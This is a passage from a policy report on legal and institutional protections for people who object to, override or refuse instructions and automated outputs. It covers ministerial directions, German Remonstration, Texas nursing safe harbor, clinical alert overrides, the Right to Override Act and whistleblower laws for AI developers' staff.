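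Little identified two judgements that she could not properly make and passed them to someone who could weigh wider considerations. She did not say the payment was wrong. Anyone who later questions the payment can see which part of the decision was hers.

The Treasury warns in its rules that a ministerial direction does not make improper spending proper, permit unlawful action or prevent a court from finding the action unlawful. In 1991 Tim Lankester, the permanent secretary of Britain's overseas aid department, objected to paying for the Pergau dam in Malaysia because he considered it a bad use of money. The foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, directed him to proceed. In 1994 the High Court ruled the funding unlawful despite the direction, because the project was economically unsound. Lankester could still show that he had objected.

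### How often officials ask for directions

Ministerial directions are rare. The Institute for Government counted 104 between 1990 and April 2024, and the government published none from 2011 to 2014. Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* gives 7 for 2018, 5 for 2019 and 19 for 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic. The government published none between 6 July and late November 2024, according to a Treasury answer in Parallel Parliament's *Ministerial Powers*. The government's online collection, *Ministerial Directions*, has headings for 2025 and 2026. The true totals may be higher, because the government does not release information about confidential directions, as Treasury minister James Murray confirmed in March 2026 (*Ministerial Powers*).

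These numbers are a poor measure of disagreement between officials and ministers. Some requests arise from a dispute. Boris Johnson, for example, instructed John Manzoni, then chief executive of the civil service, not to settle an unfair dismissal claim by the former adviser Sonia Khan, although Manzoni thought settling was better value. Other requests are made because existing legislation may not authorise the spending. Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide ‘statutory cover’* reports that two senior officials told department heads to request directions for Brexit spending if they were unsure that legislation authorised it. HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis* (2026) also covers the use of directions to let urgent spending go ahead before Parliament has authorised it. A high number of directions in a year may therefore reflect emergencies in which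 officials and ministers agreed.

A low number of ministerial directions is also hard to interpret. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) found that officials had not obtained directions for several major projects that raised clear concerns about value for money, including the National Programme for IT in the health service. The report accepted that the threat of a direction can lead a minister to drop a bad idea, but nobody knows how often this happens.

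The Treasury now requires accounting officers to assess every project in the government's major projects portfolio against the four standards in writing, and to publish a summary. They must therefore give reasons for approving such a project as well as for objecting to it.

Junior officials can't use the procedure. A Treasury answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament attributes 38 of 41 published directions to permanent or acting permanent secretaries. A caseworker who thinks an instruction breaches the Civil Service Code can complain to a manager and then to the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator. If that fails and the caseworker still feels unable to follow the instruction, the code requires them to resign.

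### The German duty to object

Germany gives a version of this protection to every official with civil-servant status. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz), "Responsibility for lawfulness", makes officials fully and personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official actions and requires them to object to orders they think unlawful. *Informations- und Fragerecht eines Abgeordneten bezüglich Remonstrationen von Beamten* (2021), a paper from the German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, describes this objection, called *Remonstration*, as both a right and a duty.

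Suppose software at a federal benefits agency lists people who appear to have been overpaid. A manager orders an official to send all of them repayment demands without first hearing their side. The official believes the law requires a hearing.

1. She raises her doubt with the manager without delay. It must concern the order's lawfulness. A complaint that the demands are unkind or a waste of money does not start the procedure.
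2. The manager repeats the order. If she still has doubts, she must take them to the next superior up.
3. That superior confirms the order. She now has to send the demands, but she is no longer responsible for their lawfulness. If she asks for the confirmation in writing, she must get it.
4. She must still refuse if the order violates human dignity, or if carrying it out is a criminal or regulatory offence and she can recognise this. Confirmation gives her no protection in these cases.

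If there is immediate danger and no time to reach the second superior, the official must carry out the first superior's order on the same terms. This exception implies that she can otherwise wait for an answer.

The release from responsibility mainly affects discipline and any attempt by the state to recover money from the official, since an injured person would normally sue the state. VBE NRW's *Remonstration* (2024), a leaflet from a teachers' union, describes the release as a result of fulfilling the duty to object. An official who silently carries out an unlawful order therefore remains responsible for it, which makes a documented objection legally safer than silent obedience.

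The procedure also solves one difficulty of objecting to software. The official cannot argue with the list, but the manager who orders its use becomes responsible for it. The manager may then have to defend a result that he does not understand either, and the obvious way to do that is to have someone check it. But section 63 does not require a check. If two superiors confirm the order without reading the objection, the official is still released from responsibility, and the people on the list are no better off.

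### What happens to those who object

Neither country's rules prevent a superior from thinking less of someone who uses them. The National Audit Office reported that accounting officers seemed to lack the confidence to challenge ministers, partly because people in government see doing so as bad for a career. It acknowledged that this report was based partly on its own perceptions from working across the civil service. *The ministerial-civil service relations reset hasn't gone to plan* (Bryer, 2026) reports that relations have since worsened, so this fear probably remains.

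The German evidence is thinner. In a bachelor's thesis, Michael Dommel claims that superiors may take an objection as personal criticism and that the official can face sanctions as severe as forced retirement. Humanistische Union's *Beamtentum ersetzen durch Beamtenmut* argues that secure government jobs attract cautious people who are unlikely to risk them. Both claims are plausible but not based on measurements. Germany has no public list of objections that a researcher could start from. The parliamentary research paper arose from a question about when the federal government may refuse to tell a member of parliament about objections by agency heads, in particular to protect the agency heads' personal data.

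No published study seems to have compared the later careers of British or German officials who objected with those of similar officials who did not. A few well-known individuals suffered no obvious harm. Lankester moved to another department as permanent secretary in 1994. Matthew Rycroft, the permanent secretary at the Home Office, asked for a direction in April 2022 on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because he lacked evidence that it would deter enough people to be worth its cost. He stayed in the post until 2025. But both had reached the top of the civil service before they objected, and an official who expected punishment might never have objected.

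Even complete British records might not show whether requesting a direction makes an accounting officer more likely to leave. If 60 officers had requested directions, and 20 percent of comparable officials leave their posts within two years, 12 of the 60 would be expected to leave anyway. If requesting a direction raised the rate to 30 percent, 18 would leave, but chance alone would produce 18 or more departures about one time in 20. Routine requests, such as those for Brexit spending, would make the effect even harder to detect. Interviews with officials who considered a request and decided against it would probably reveal more than the records of those who made one.

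### The Texas nursing safe harbor

Under section 303.005 of the Texas Occupations Code, a nurse who believes an assignment would violate her duty to a patient can invoke *safe harbor*, which means requesting a review by a committee of nurses while still carrying out the assignment. Employers with at least eight nurses generally need such a committee.

Suppose a supervisor assigns a nurse ten patients for a night shift and tells her to rely on the monitoring software to warn her of trouble. If she thinks ten is too many, she has to invoke safe harbor before accepting the assignment, or during the shift if the assignment changes and becomes unsafe. A brief written request is enough at first, or an oral one if a patient needs her immediately, and she completes a fuller form before she leaves work. The committee normally has 14 days to decide whether the assignment violated her duty, and a nurse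 administrator then reviews its decision.

A nurse who has requested safe harbor can usually do the work while the request is under review. If she made the request in good faith, the state nursing board cannot discipline her for accepting the assignment during that time, and her employer cannot punish her for asking. The board's rules still require her to refuse an assignment that would be criminal or unprofessional, or one for which she lacks such basic skills that patients would face an unjustifiable risk.

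Safe harbor protection has large gaps. A patient injured during the shift can still sue the nurse. The protection also does not cover a mistake unrelated to the request, such as giving a patient the wrong drug, or anything the nurse did before making the request. A nurse who discovers at 3 a.m. that a patient has deteriorated unnoticed cannot invoke it for the earlier hours. Automation complacency makes this limitation serious, because a nurse who trusts the software may not realise that the assignment is unsafe until the software fails.

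Safe harbor has an advantage over a ministerial direction because a committee of the nurse's peers considers whether she was right, while a minister only has to insist. The committee's decision comes too late for the patients on that shift, but the hospital could change its staffing before the next one. A nurse administrator who believes in good faith that the committee misjudged the nurse's duty can depart from its decision.

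The law keeps these proceedings confidential, which may encourage nurses to speak openly but also makes the system hard to evaluate. A hospital with many requests could have dangerous staffing or nurses who trust the process, while one with none could be well run or have nurses who are afraid to ask. To find out whether safe harbor protects careers, a researcher would need to compare nurses who invoked it with colleagues on similar shifts who didn't.

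### Pilots who depart from the rules

In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations makes the pilot in command the final authority on the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot does not need permission first, but must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. Airline captains must report such departures within ten days of returning to their home base, even if the FAA does not ask.

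The report records the override so that the regulator can judge whether there was an emergency and whether the pilot departed from the rules further than necessary. A captain who descends without clearance because the cabin has lost pressure can easily justify the descent, but would find it harder to justify ignoring air traffic control after reaching a safe altitude. Pilots whose own carelessness caused the emergency have also had trouble using it as a defence.

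A separate rule on air traffic control, section 91.123, lets pilots deviate from a controller's instruction in order to follow a TCAS advisory. An American crew facing the same conflict as the Tupolev's crew over Überlingen could therefore rely on a clear rule.

Pilots can also report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names from reports and returns a dated strip as proof of filing. The FAA cannot use the reports to penalise pilots, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record it, but it will waive a fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot filed within ten days, and the pilot had not committed another violation in the previous five years.

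That last condition excludes most overrides because they are deliberate. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot and climbs too high may qualify for the waiver, but one who deliberately leaves an assigned altitude because of severe icing does not and needs the emergency rule instead. If the FAA decides that the icing was not an emergency, a prompt and honest report to NASA will not prevent a penalty.

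People have sent NASA more than two million reports since 1976, which shows that they find reporting worthwhile. The reports have also helped to identify hazards. The total does not show how many licences the waiver has saved, or whether pilots who override a directive in good faith fare better with their airlines.

### Reasons typed into clinical alerts

A doctor who dismisses a drug alert often has to choose a reason from a menu or type one. An entry such as "Patient has taken both drugs for six years without problems" would make it harder for a lawyer to argue that the doctor dismissed the alert without thinking.

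The entry can also commit the doctor to doing something. If she types "will monitor potassium" and then orders no blood test, the record shows that she recognised the danger and failed to do what she thought necessary. A false reason is even worse, because a rushed doctor who selects the first item on the menu to clear the screen may have to explain at trial why she recorded something untrue.

Such entries are common because alerts are frequent. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Karen Nanji and colleagues, 2014) found that clinicians overrode about half of some 157,000 alerts. Reviewers judged about half of a sample of those overrides to be appropriate. An override on its own is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, and the typed reason is important in deciding whether a particular override was justified.

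Override reasons can also expose faults in the system. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Skye Aaron and colleagues searched doctors' free-text override reasons for signs of irritation and used them to find malfunctioning alerts. A comment such as "this patient has no left foot" under a reminder to examine both feet shows that the hospital's software needs fixing. But the hospital can find such faults only if somebody reads the comments. If it opens them only after an injury, they remain evidence about the doctor.

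### Reasons required only for disagreement

Many systems require overseers to explain why they disagree, but not why they agree. The UK Home Office uses one such system, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, to recommend action in immigration cases. The campaign group Privacy International, which obtained documents about the system, reported in 2024 that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but could accept one without an explanation. The Home Office described the tool as a rules-based aid to managing its workload and stressed that a person reviews every recommendation.

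A little extra writing can have a large effect when managers count finished cases. Suppose an official works 400 minutes a day and each case takes 10 minutes, so someone who accepts every recommendation finishes 40 cases. Writing a reason for a rejection takes another 12 minutes. An official who rejects one recommendation in ten then averages 11.2 minutes per case and finishes about 36. Her manager sees that she finishes about 10 percent fewer cases than her colleagues, but does not see from that figure which errors she caught.

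The record is one-sided as well, so if she and a colleague who accepted everything both make mistakes, hers are easier to prove.

A medical trial gives the best evidence that asking people for reasons changes their decisions. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker et al., 2016) tested several ways to discourage antibiotics for respiratory infections that do not need them. In one, doctors who still prescribed an antibiotic were asked to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If they typed nothing, the record showed "no justification given". Inappropriate prescribing in that group fell from 23.2 to 5.2 percent. It also fell without the intervention, from 24.1 to 13.1 percent, so the paper attributes a drop of about 7 percentage points to asking for reasons.

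In that trial, the one-sided burden was useful because the guideline was usually right and the doctors were prescribing too much. The same burden would work against patients or migrants whenever the recommendation was wrong. An agency that wants its staff to catch errors therefore has a weaker case for such a rule than one that wants consistent treatment.

Requiring officials to explain acceptances as well as overrides would take a lot of time. If the immigration official and her colleagues had to spend 12 minutes writing an explanation in every case, each would finish only 18 cases a day. An agency could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances, which would reduce the imbalance and let auditors compare them with the reasons given for overrides. It could also have officials record a view before they see the recommendation, as the radiologists did in the double-reading experiment,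 so that they do the same initial work whether they end up agreeing or disagreeing.

### Staff who certify a system's output

A certificate that someone has reviewed an output can look like a safeguard even when the signer can do little about errors. Software faults in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, produced apparent cash shortfalls. Subpostmasters, who ran branches as independent contractors, regularly had to confirm their accounts to continue trading. In 2019 the High Court found that they could not dispute a figure within Horizon and had to telephone a helpline instead.

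Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, saw a shortfall double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Because she could not explain the shortfall, she confirmed accounts that did not match the cash in her branch. The Post Office prosecuted her over a shortfall of about £36,000, and she pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in 2021. Her confirmation gave prosecutors their evidence without making the accounts more reliable. They would not have had that evidence if Horizon had let her mark the figure as disputed.

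An accounting officer also personally signs a department's accounts, but can ask for a direction before accepting a doubtful payment and has finance staff to investigate unusual figures. The subpostmasters had neither of these safeguards. A signature is much more likely to add control when the person can refuse to sign and still keep working.

Reviewers may also have the power to refuse but no time to use it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off denials of more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program had compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments. Cigna disputed this, saying the process sped up payment and did not deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment.

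At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of about 78 doctors working full time for two months. On these figures, the company had not paid for the reviews that the signatures implied. A doctor who signed could still face questions from a medical board, even though the company had decided how the work would be done.

It is unclear whether signing makes people more honest. A well-known 2012 paper claimed that people cheated less if they signed a declaration before filling in a form rather than afterwards. Ariella Kristal and colleagues (2020) could not reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because some of its data appeared to be fabricated. These studies compared signing before with signing after, so they do not show whether signing is better than not signing. They also tested honesty,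 whereas an overseer who certifies a wrong output may be honest but have missed the error.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require at least two competent people to verify and confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can make exceptions for police, border and asylum work. Either reviewer can stop the action by refusing to confirm. But two-person crews in flight simulations missed as many automation errors as people working alone, so a second confirmation may add less protection than it seems to. The Act also requires the system's log to identify the people who verified each match. Investigators of a wrongful arrest will be able to find both names, but the log doesn't have to show how long either person spent comparing the faces.

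## Legal protection from retaliation

German officials who object to an order and Texas nurses who invoke safe harbor usually still carry out the instruction. People who act on their disagreement need a different kind of protection, because an employer can demote or dismiss them even if no court would hold them liable for any harm. Laws against *retaliation* limit this power, but most are meant for employees who report wrongdoing, so they often do not cover an overseer who simply disagrees with a system's output.

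### Overriding, refusing and reporting

Suppose a hospital's software recommends a dose that a nurse thinks is too high, and she withholds it while she calls the doctor. She has overridden a directive, but nobody has broken the law, so a typical whistleblower statute gives her no claim if her manager lowers her evaluation for it. If the manager orders her to record a safety check that nobody performed and she declines, she has refused an unlawful order. If she tells a regulator that the software miscalculates doses, she has reported a concern.

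AIR21, an American aviation law passed in 2000, protects reports of safety violations more explicitly than refusals to work. The text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* forbids aviation employers to punish an employee for giving the employer or the federal government information about a safety violation, but it does not mention refusals. According to the Teamsters' *Whistleblower Protection for Employees in the Aviation Industry*, the Secretary of Labor interprets the statute to protect employees who refuse to work because they reasonably believe that conditions are unsafe. *Whistleblowers Air Carriers* (2013), a fact sheet from the aviation union PASS, gives the same interpretation. A mechanic who refuses to sign off a repair therefore relies on an official's interpretation, which a court could reject.

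The FAA investigates only the alleged safety violation, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, decides whether the employer retaliated.

Employees outside specially regulated industries often have to rely on state court decisions for protection. In *Sabine Pilot Service v Hauck* (1985), a deckhand said his employer had fired him for refusing to illegally pump a boat's bilges into the water. The employer said it had fired him for neglecting other duties. The Texas Supreme Court ruled that employees can sue over such a firing, but only if refusing to break the law was the sole reason for it. This test is hard to pass because an employer can usually find some other fault in an employee's work.

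### The burden of proof in the aviation statute

Section 42121(b) of AIR21 divides the burden of proof between employee and employer. The employee has to show that the protected act contributed to the penalty. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have imposed the same penalty anyway. Congress has extended this rule to other industries, including railways, and the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Parker v. BNSF Railway Co.* (2025).

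Curtis Rookaird was a conductor for the railway company BNSF. On 23 February 2010 he and two crewmates were moving 42 railcars into storage in Washington state and stopped to test the air brakes, which took 20 to 40 minutes. A manager asked over the radio why they were testing but did not tell them to stop. Five hours into the shift the cars were still not in place, and supervisors called the crew in. Rookaird recorded his finishing time as 8:30 p.m. when it was 8:02 and did not sign the form. He then stayed to argue with a colleague after a supervisor had twice told him to go home. BNSF fired him the next month for inefficiency, dishonesty, failing to sign the form and disobeying instructions.

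Railway law expressly protects employees who refuse to violate a safety regulation, and Rookaird claimed that BNSF had fired him for testing the brakes. The trial judge applied the two steps to his claim.

1. *Contribution.* Rookaird's side had to show that the brake test more likely than not played some part in the dismissal. It did, because BNSF had cited inefficiency and the test had caused some of the delay. Even a very small part was enough, and he did not have to prove that anyone at BNSF meant to retaliate.
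2. *Same action anyway.* BNSF had to prove that it would have fired him without the test. Its rules made dishonesty and insubordination each sufficient grounds for dismissal. Its crews tested brakes hundreds of times a day. His two crewmates had taken part in the same test and kept their jobs.

The judge found BNSF's evidence clear and convincing, and eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision. Hoff (2025) reported in *High Court Skips Ex-BNSF Conductor's Retaliation Suit* that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that November. The dispute lasted more than fifteen years. Rookaird had won a jury verdict in 2016, but an appeals court set it aside, and he died before the second trial.

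BNSF won even though it needed clear and convincing evidence, which has to leave the judge with a firm belief that the employer's account is highly probable. No court has fixed a percentage, but if a judge thought there was a 65 percent chance that the employer would have dismissed the worker anyway, the employer would win under the ordinary civil standard and should lose under this one. The U.S. Department of Labor's *STAA Whistleblower Digest* explains that an employee can meet the first step even when the employer's stated reason is true, if it was only one of the reasons.

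This division of the burden of proof would help someone like Amber Lynch, the NaviHealth coordinator who blamed her dismissal partly on a length-of-stay target. If the law had protected her decisions to extend care, she would only have had to show that they contributed to her dismissal. NaviHealth would then have needed strong evidence that it dismissed other coordinators for late paperwork alone.

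The same provision, as quoted in the DOL Administrative Review Board's *Palmer v. Canadian National Railway*, requires the Labor Department to dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the employee makes an initial showing that protected activity contributed to the employer's action. It also cannot investigate if the employer can already prove its defence. An employee who has no documents may therefore lose before an OSHA investigator interviews any witnesses.

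### The Right to Override Act

In October 2025, Senator Edward Markey, who as a congressman had defended Allan McDonald after the *Challenger* disaster, introduced a bill that would protect overrides themselves. The Office of Senator Markey's *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025) claims that health workers often cannot override AI, or face sanctions for doing so, but gives no figures. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists three Democratic sponsors and no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

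The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) covers licensed health professionals and the organisations they work for, including insurers, so it would probably have covered NaviHealth's nurses and therapists as well as hospital nurses. The bill applies to software that produces a recommendation or prediction from clinical guidelines or patterns in data, so it would include simple rule-based alerts.

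The bill would require employers to let professionals override an output "in a timely manner" if they are acting within their scope of practice (the work their licence allows) and judge that the override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It does not define "timely". A rule that makes a nurse find a physician before rejecting a sepsis alert might violate this requirement if the nurse may lawfully make that decision alone. It probably would not if rejecting the alert meant changing a treatment that only a physician can order.

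The bill would require the employer's policy to prohibit sharing data on how often an identifiable professional follows or rejects the software's advice. The employer could still study how well the software performs. For example, managers could learn that nurses reject 80 percent of an alert's warnings and fix the alert, but they could not circulate a ranking of the nurses who reject it most. The bill restricts sharing this data but not collecting it, and it leaves unclear whether a supervisor may look at data the employer already holds.

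Section 201 would forbid an employer to take "adverse employment action" against a professional for an override that meets these conditions. The term includes dismissal, demotion, a retaliatory investigation, a worse schedule, a missed promotion and a poor performance review. The section would therefore cover much of what this report calls career risk, although it could not stop colleagues from avoiding the professional.

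*Damages.* An employee who wins in court could receive her actual losses, such as unpaid wages, or up to three times those losses. The court could also add $5,000 to $20,000 for each violation of section 201. If an unlawful demotion cost a nurse $30,000, she could receive up to $90,000 plus this added amount, and the employer might have to pay her legal fees. For retaliation against someone who complains about a violation or exercises a right under the bill, the added amount is $10,000 to $100,000. A court could reinstate the nurse while the case continued, and an arbitration clause in her contract could not prevent her from suing. The Labor Department could separately fine the employer up to $76,987 for a violation, or ten times that for a repeated one.

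The bill's drafting may weaken the right to sue. The bill applies section 42121(b)'s burden of proof to complaints under the subsection on Labor Department enforcement, but the next subsection, which contains the right to sue, has no rule on the burden of proof. A court might require a nurse who sues directly to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not overridden the software, which is much harder than proving that the override contributed to her firing. An amendment of a few words would fix this.

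### What section 303 leaves out

Under Section 303, the bill does not protect professionals from malpractice or negligence claims over care they provide by overriding the software. A nurse who withholds a recommended dose could keep her job and still lose a lawsuit if the patient dies. The bill would remove fear of retaliation as a reason to follow a doubtful alert, but professionals could still follow it for fear of being sued. Mock jurors have judged professionals especially harshly for rejecting advice that turned out to be right.

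The restrictions on data have the same limit. An individual's override data can be shared in civil, criminal or administrative cases that involve malpractice, negligence or any violation of law. An injured patient's lawyer could try to show that a doctor had rejected hundreds of alerts, although the judge would have to decide whether this was relevant. The doctor could also use the data in her defence, for example to show that most of those alerts were false and that her colleagues rejected them just as often. Administrative cases would presumably include hearings before a licensing board.

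A good reason for section 303 is that a patient injured by a careless override should be able to claim compensation, which immunity would prevent. The bill could instead have required employers to insure staff for overrides made in good faith, as many already do.

### Employers' case for discipline

Employers have a reasonable objection to Section 303. A hospital is normally liable for its nurses' negligence, so under the bill it could have to pay for an override that it could not punish. The hospital also needs to act before a patient is hurt. If a nurse dismisses 200 alerts in a month without opening any charts, a sensible manager would retrain her, and might remove her from the ward if she continued. Evidence that most bail judges' overrides did no better than chance is also a reason not to assume that professionals generally override well.

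Hospitals made this argument against a similar California bill, AB 2575. The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) warned that employers would risk liability if they responded to a clinician's error through peer review or discipline. Doctors' organisations, including the California Medical Association, also opposed the bill.

The federal bill is more open to this criticism than its section on scope of practice suggests. In Rookaird's case, a judge could separate the brake test from the false timesheet, but when an employer disciplines someone for a careless override, the protected act and the alleged misconduct are the same event. The override has therefore contributed to the penalty, and the employer can hardly prove that it would have imposed the penalty without it. Its only real defence would be that the override did not meet the bill's conditions. Those conditions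 refer to the professional's own judgement and do not require it to be reasonable. An employer could argue that someone who clicks through alerts without reading them has exercised no judgement, but it would have a much weaker case against a nurse who thought about the patient and reached a conclusion that no competent colleague would share.

California's legislators tried to address these concerns. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575* (2026), amendments in April limited the ban to retaliation based "solely" on a worker's override of the software or reliance on it, and preserved the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. Under this wording, a hospital could discipline a nurse for failing to examine a patient. If the wording remained in August, the hospitals' warning was overstated by then. Unlike the federal bill, the California bill also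 protected workers who followed the software.

The word "solely" creates the same problem that the Texas rule created for the deckhand. An employer could defeat a claim by adding a second genuine reason, such as late paperwork. Rookaird's claim would have failed at once under this test, because BNSF had several reasons for firing him. The word gives managers enough freedom to deal with carelessness, but it also makes retaliation easy to hide.

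CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the state's labor commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The second objection has some merit. Texas avoids this problem by having a committee of nurses review safe harbor requests, and a revised California bill could do something similar.

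The veto also blocked a rule in AB 2575 that would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they were not liable because a clinician's failure to override a wrong output broke the chain of causation. National Nurses United (2026) said the rule would prevent them from scapegoating health workers. The April version of the bill still let defendants present evidence of other people's fault, so a court could have assigned part of the blame to the clinician, but the clinician's mistake would not have excused developers and hospitals.

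Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had demanded. From January 2027, AB 1979 requires health facilities and physicians to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers exercise independent judgement when software informs care. Professional boards will enforce it. From July 2027, SB 947 will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing anyone on the basis of software output alone. If a program flags a nurse for rejecting too many alerts, a manager will need other evidence to discipline her, such as a review of her work. Holland & Knight's summary doesn't mention a right under either law for a nurse to claim compensation if her employer punishes her for a particular override.

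### Federal employees who refuse unlawful orders

US federal civil servants have a clearer right to refuse. An agency may not take action against employees for refusing an order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation.

Congress added the reference to rules and regulations in 2017, through the Follow the Rules Act, to reverse a court ruling against Timothy Rainey, a State Department official. Rainey had refused an order to tell a contractor to rehire a subcontractor because he believed doing so would violate federal purchasing regulations, and the department took away his duties on the contract. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the statute protected only refusals to violate a "law", which did not include a regulation.

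The change matters to people who work with automated systems because regulations often set the procedures those systems must follow. Suppose a regulation requires a hearing before an agency cuts off a benefit, and a manager tells a caseworker to stop payments to everyone on a computer-generated list before holding any hearings. She can refuse and claim protection. If the agency has held the hearings and she refuses only because she thinks the software has misjudged a family, the statute does not protect her, because following the list breaks no rule.

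Refusing is also riskier than reporting. A federal whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that a disclosure shows a violation. But the provision on refusals refers to an order that would require a violation, so an employee who honestly misreads the regulation may have no protection. A cautious employee would ask a government lawyer and put the objection in writing before refusing. The burden of proof in both reporting and refusal cases resembles AIR21's.

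Two developments in 2025 and 2026 weakened these rights in practice. From April to October 2025, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides federal employees' appeals, had too few members to issue final decisions. In February 2026, the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a category of policy-related jobs whose holders the government could dismiss without the usual right of appeal. The government expected the category to cover about 50,000 positions.

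The statute on refusals and whistleblowing excludes jobs that the government has exempted because of their policy-making character. Agencies must adopt their own rules against retaliation for employees in the new category, but those employees lose access to the independent bodies that enforce the statute. An official who refuses an order may have to ask the agency that gave it to decide whether she was right to refuse. People who work on policy are also more likely than most to receive an order whose legality is uncertain.

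### Staff of AI developers

Employees who test AI models before release face a related choice when managers want to release a model the testers consider unsafe. Laws that address this situation protect disclosures.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bipartisan bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of that Act, with protection from 2 August 2026.

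| Law | Who it covers | Protected subjects | Who may receive the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
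| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal the technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone in the company who can act on it |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and their staff, trainees, volunteers and shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and in limited circumstances the public |

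SB 53's coverage is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A tester who finds that a model gives dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time would have difficulty meeting that definition, even if the total harm could be large. The law does not cover contractors or engineers with no safety responsibilities. The tester and the engineer can turn to California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report legal violations or refuse to take part in them. But releasing a dangerous model may not violate any law, and the general law does not normally cover contractors.

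The European directive covers more people than SB 53 and makes retaliation easier to prove. If a person shows that she made a protected report and then suffered a detriment, the court presumes that the two are linked, and the employer has to justify its action. SB 53 uses the American approach, under which she must first show that her disclosure contributed to the employer's action.

The EU protection is less useful to overseers than it appears, because it depends on a breach of the AI Act, and the duty to give overseers of high-risk systems enough training and authority does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A caseworker who reports today that her department punishes every override would not be reporting a breach of that duty. The directive could still cover her, independently of the AI Act, if her report reveals other breaches, such as misuse of personal data. The Act's bans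 on certain uses and its rules for general-purpose models already apply, so someone who reports that a developer has hidden a serious incident from regulators has a stronger claim.

These laws would all protect a tester more for reporting her concerns than for refusing to approve a release. She would be wise to do both, so that if the company dismisses her, it has to explain why it dismissed someone who had made a protected disclosure.

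### How often retaliation complaints succeed

In OSHA's yearly data on retaliation complaints, only a few percent of closed cases have ended in a formal finding for the employee, while settlements have been many times more common. Richard Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007) examined more than 700 decisions under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report corporate fraud and uses the same burden of proof as AIR21. During the Act's first three years, employees won 3.6 percent of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5 percent of those that reached an administrative judge. Many lost on legal questions, such as whether the law covered their employer, before anyone weighed the employer's reasons, so the favourable burden of proof did not help them.

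These rates do not show how likely an employee with a good case is to get a remedy. Suppose 100 employees complain, of whom 20 withdraw, 22 settle, 56 lose and 2 win. The official success rate is 2 percent, but 24 people receive something. Employers have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so the cases that remain are weaker on average. But counting every settlement as a success would also be misleading, because a settlement may be only a few weeks' pay for someone whose career has ended.

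The figures also leave out people who never complained. AIR21 gives an employee only 90 days to file a complaint, and someone who expects to find another job may prefer not to accuse a former employer publicly. OSHA counts complaints by statute rather than by what the employee did, so its data provide no success rate for employees punished for overriding a system.

Comparisons with colleagues who did not report anything are more informative. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs were about ten times as likely as their peers to face discipline within a year of reporting misconduct. Retaliation is one explanation. Another is that some employees who already expected discipline reported misconduct in the hope of protection. The comparison cannot show how many did so, but this seems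 unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

### Surveys and later careers

Surveys can reach people who never filed a complaint, but their estimates vary widely. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research organisation, 44 percent of US employees who had reported misconduct said in 2017 that they had experienced retaliation, and 79 percent said so in 2020. Employers' behaviour is unlikely to have changed that much in three years. Respondents decide for themselves whether an unfriendly manager or a missed promotion was a response to their report, so the result can change with the sample, the wording of the questions and the mood at work.

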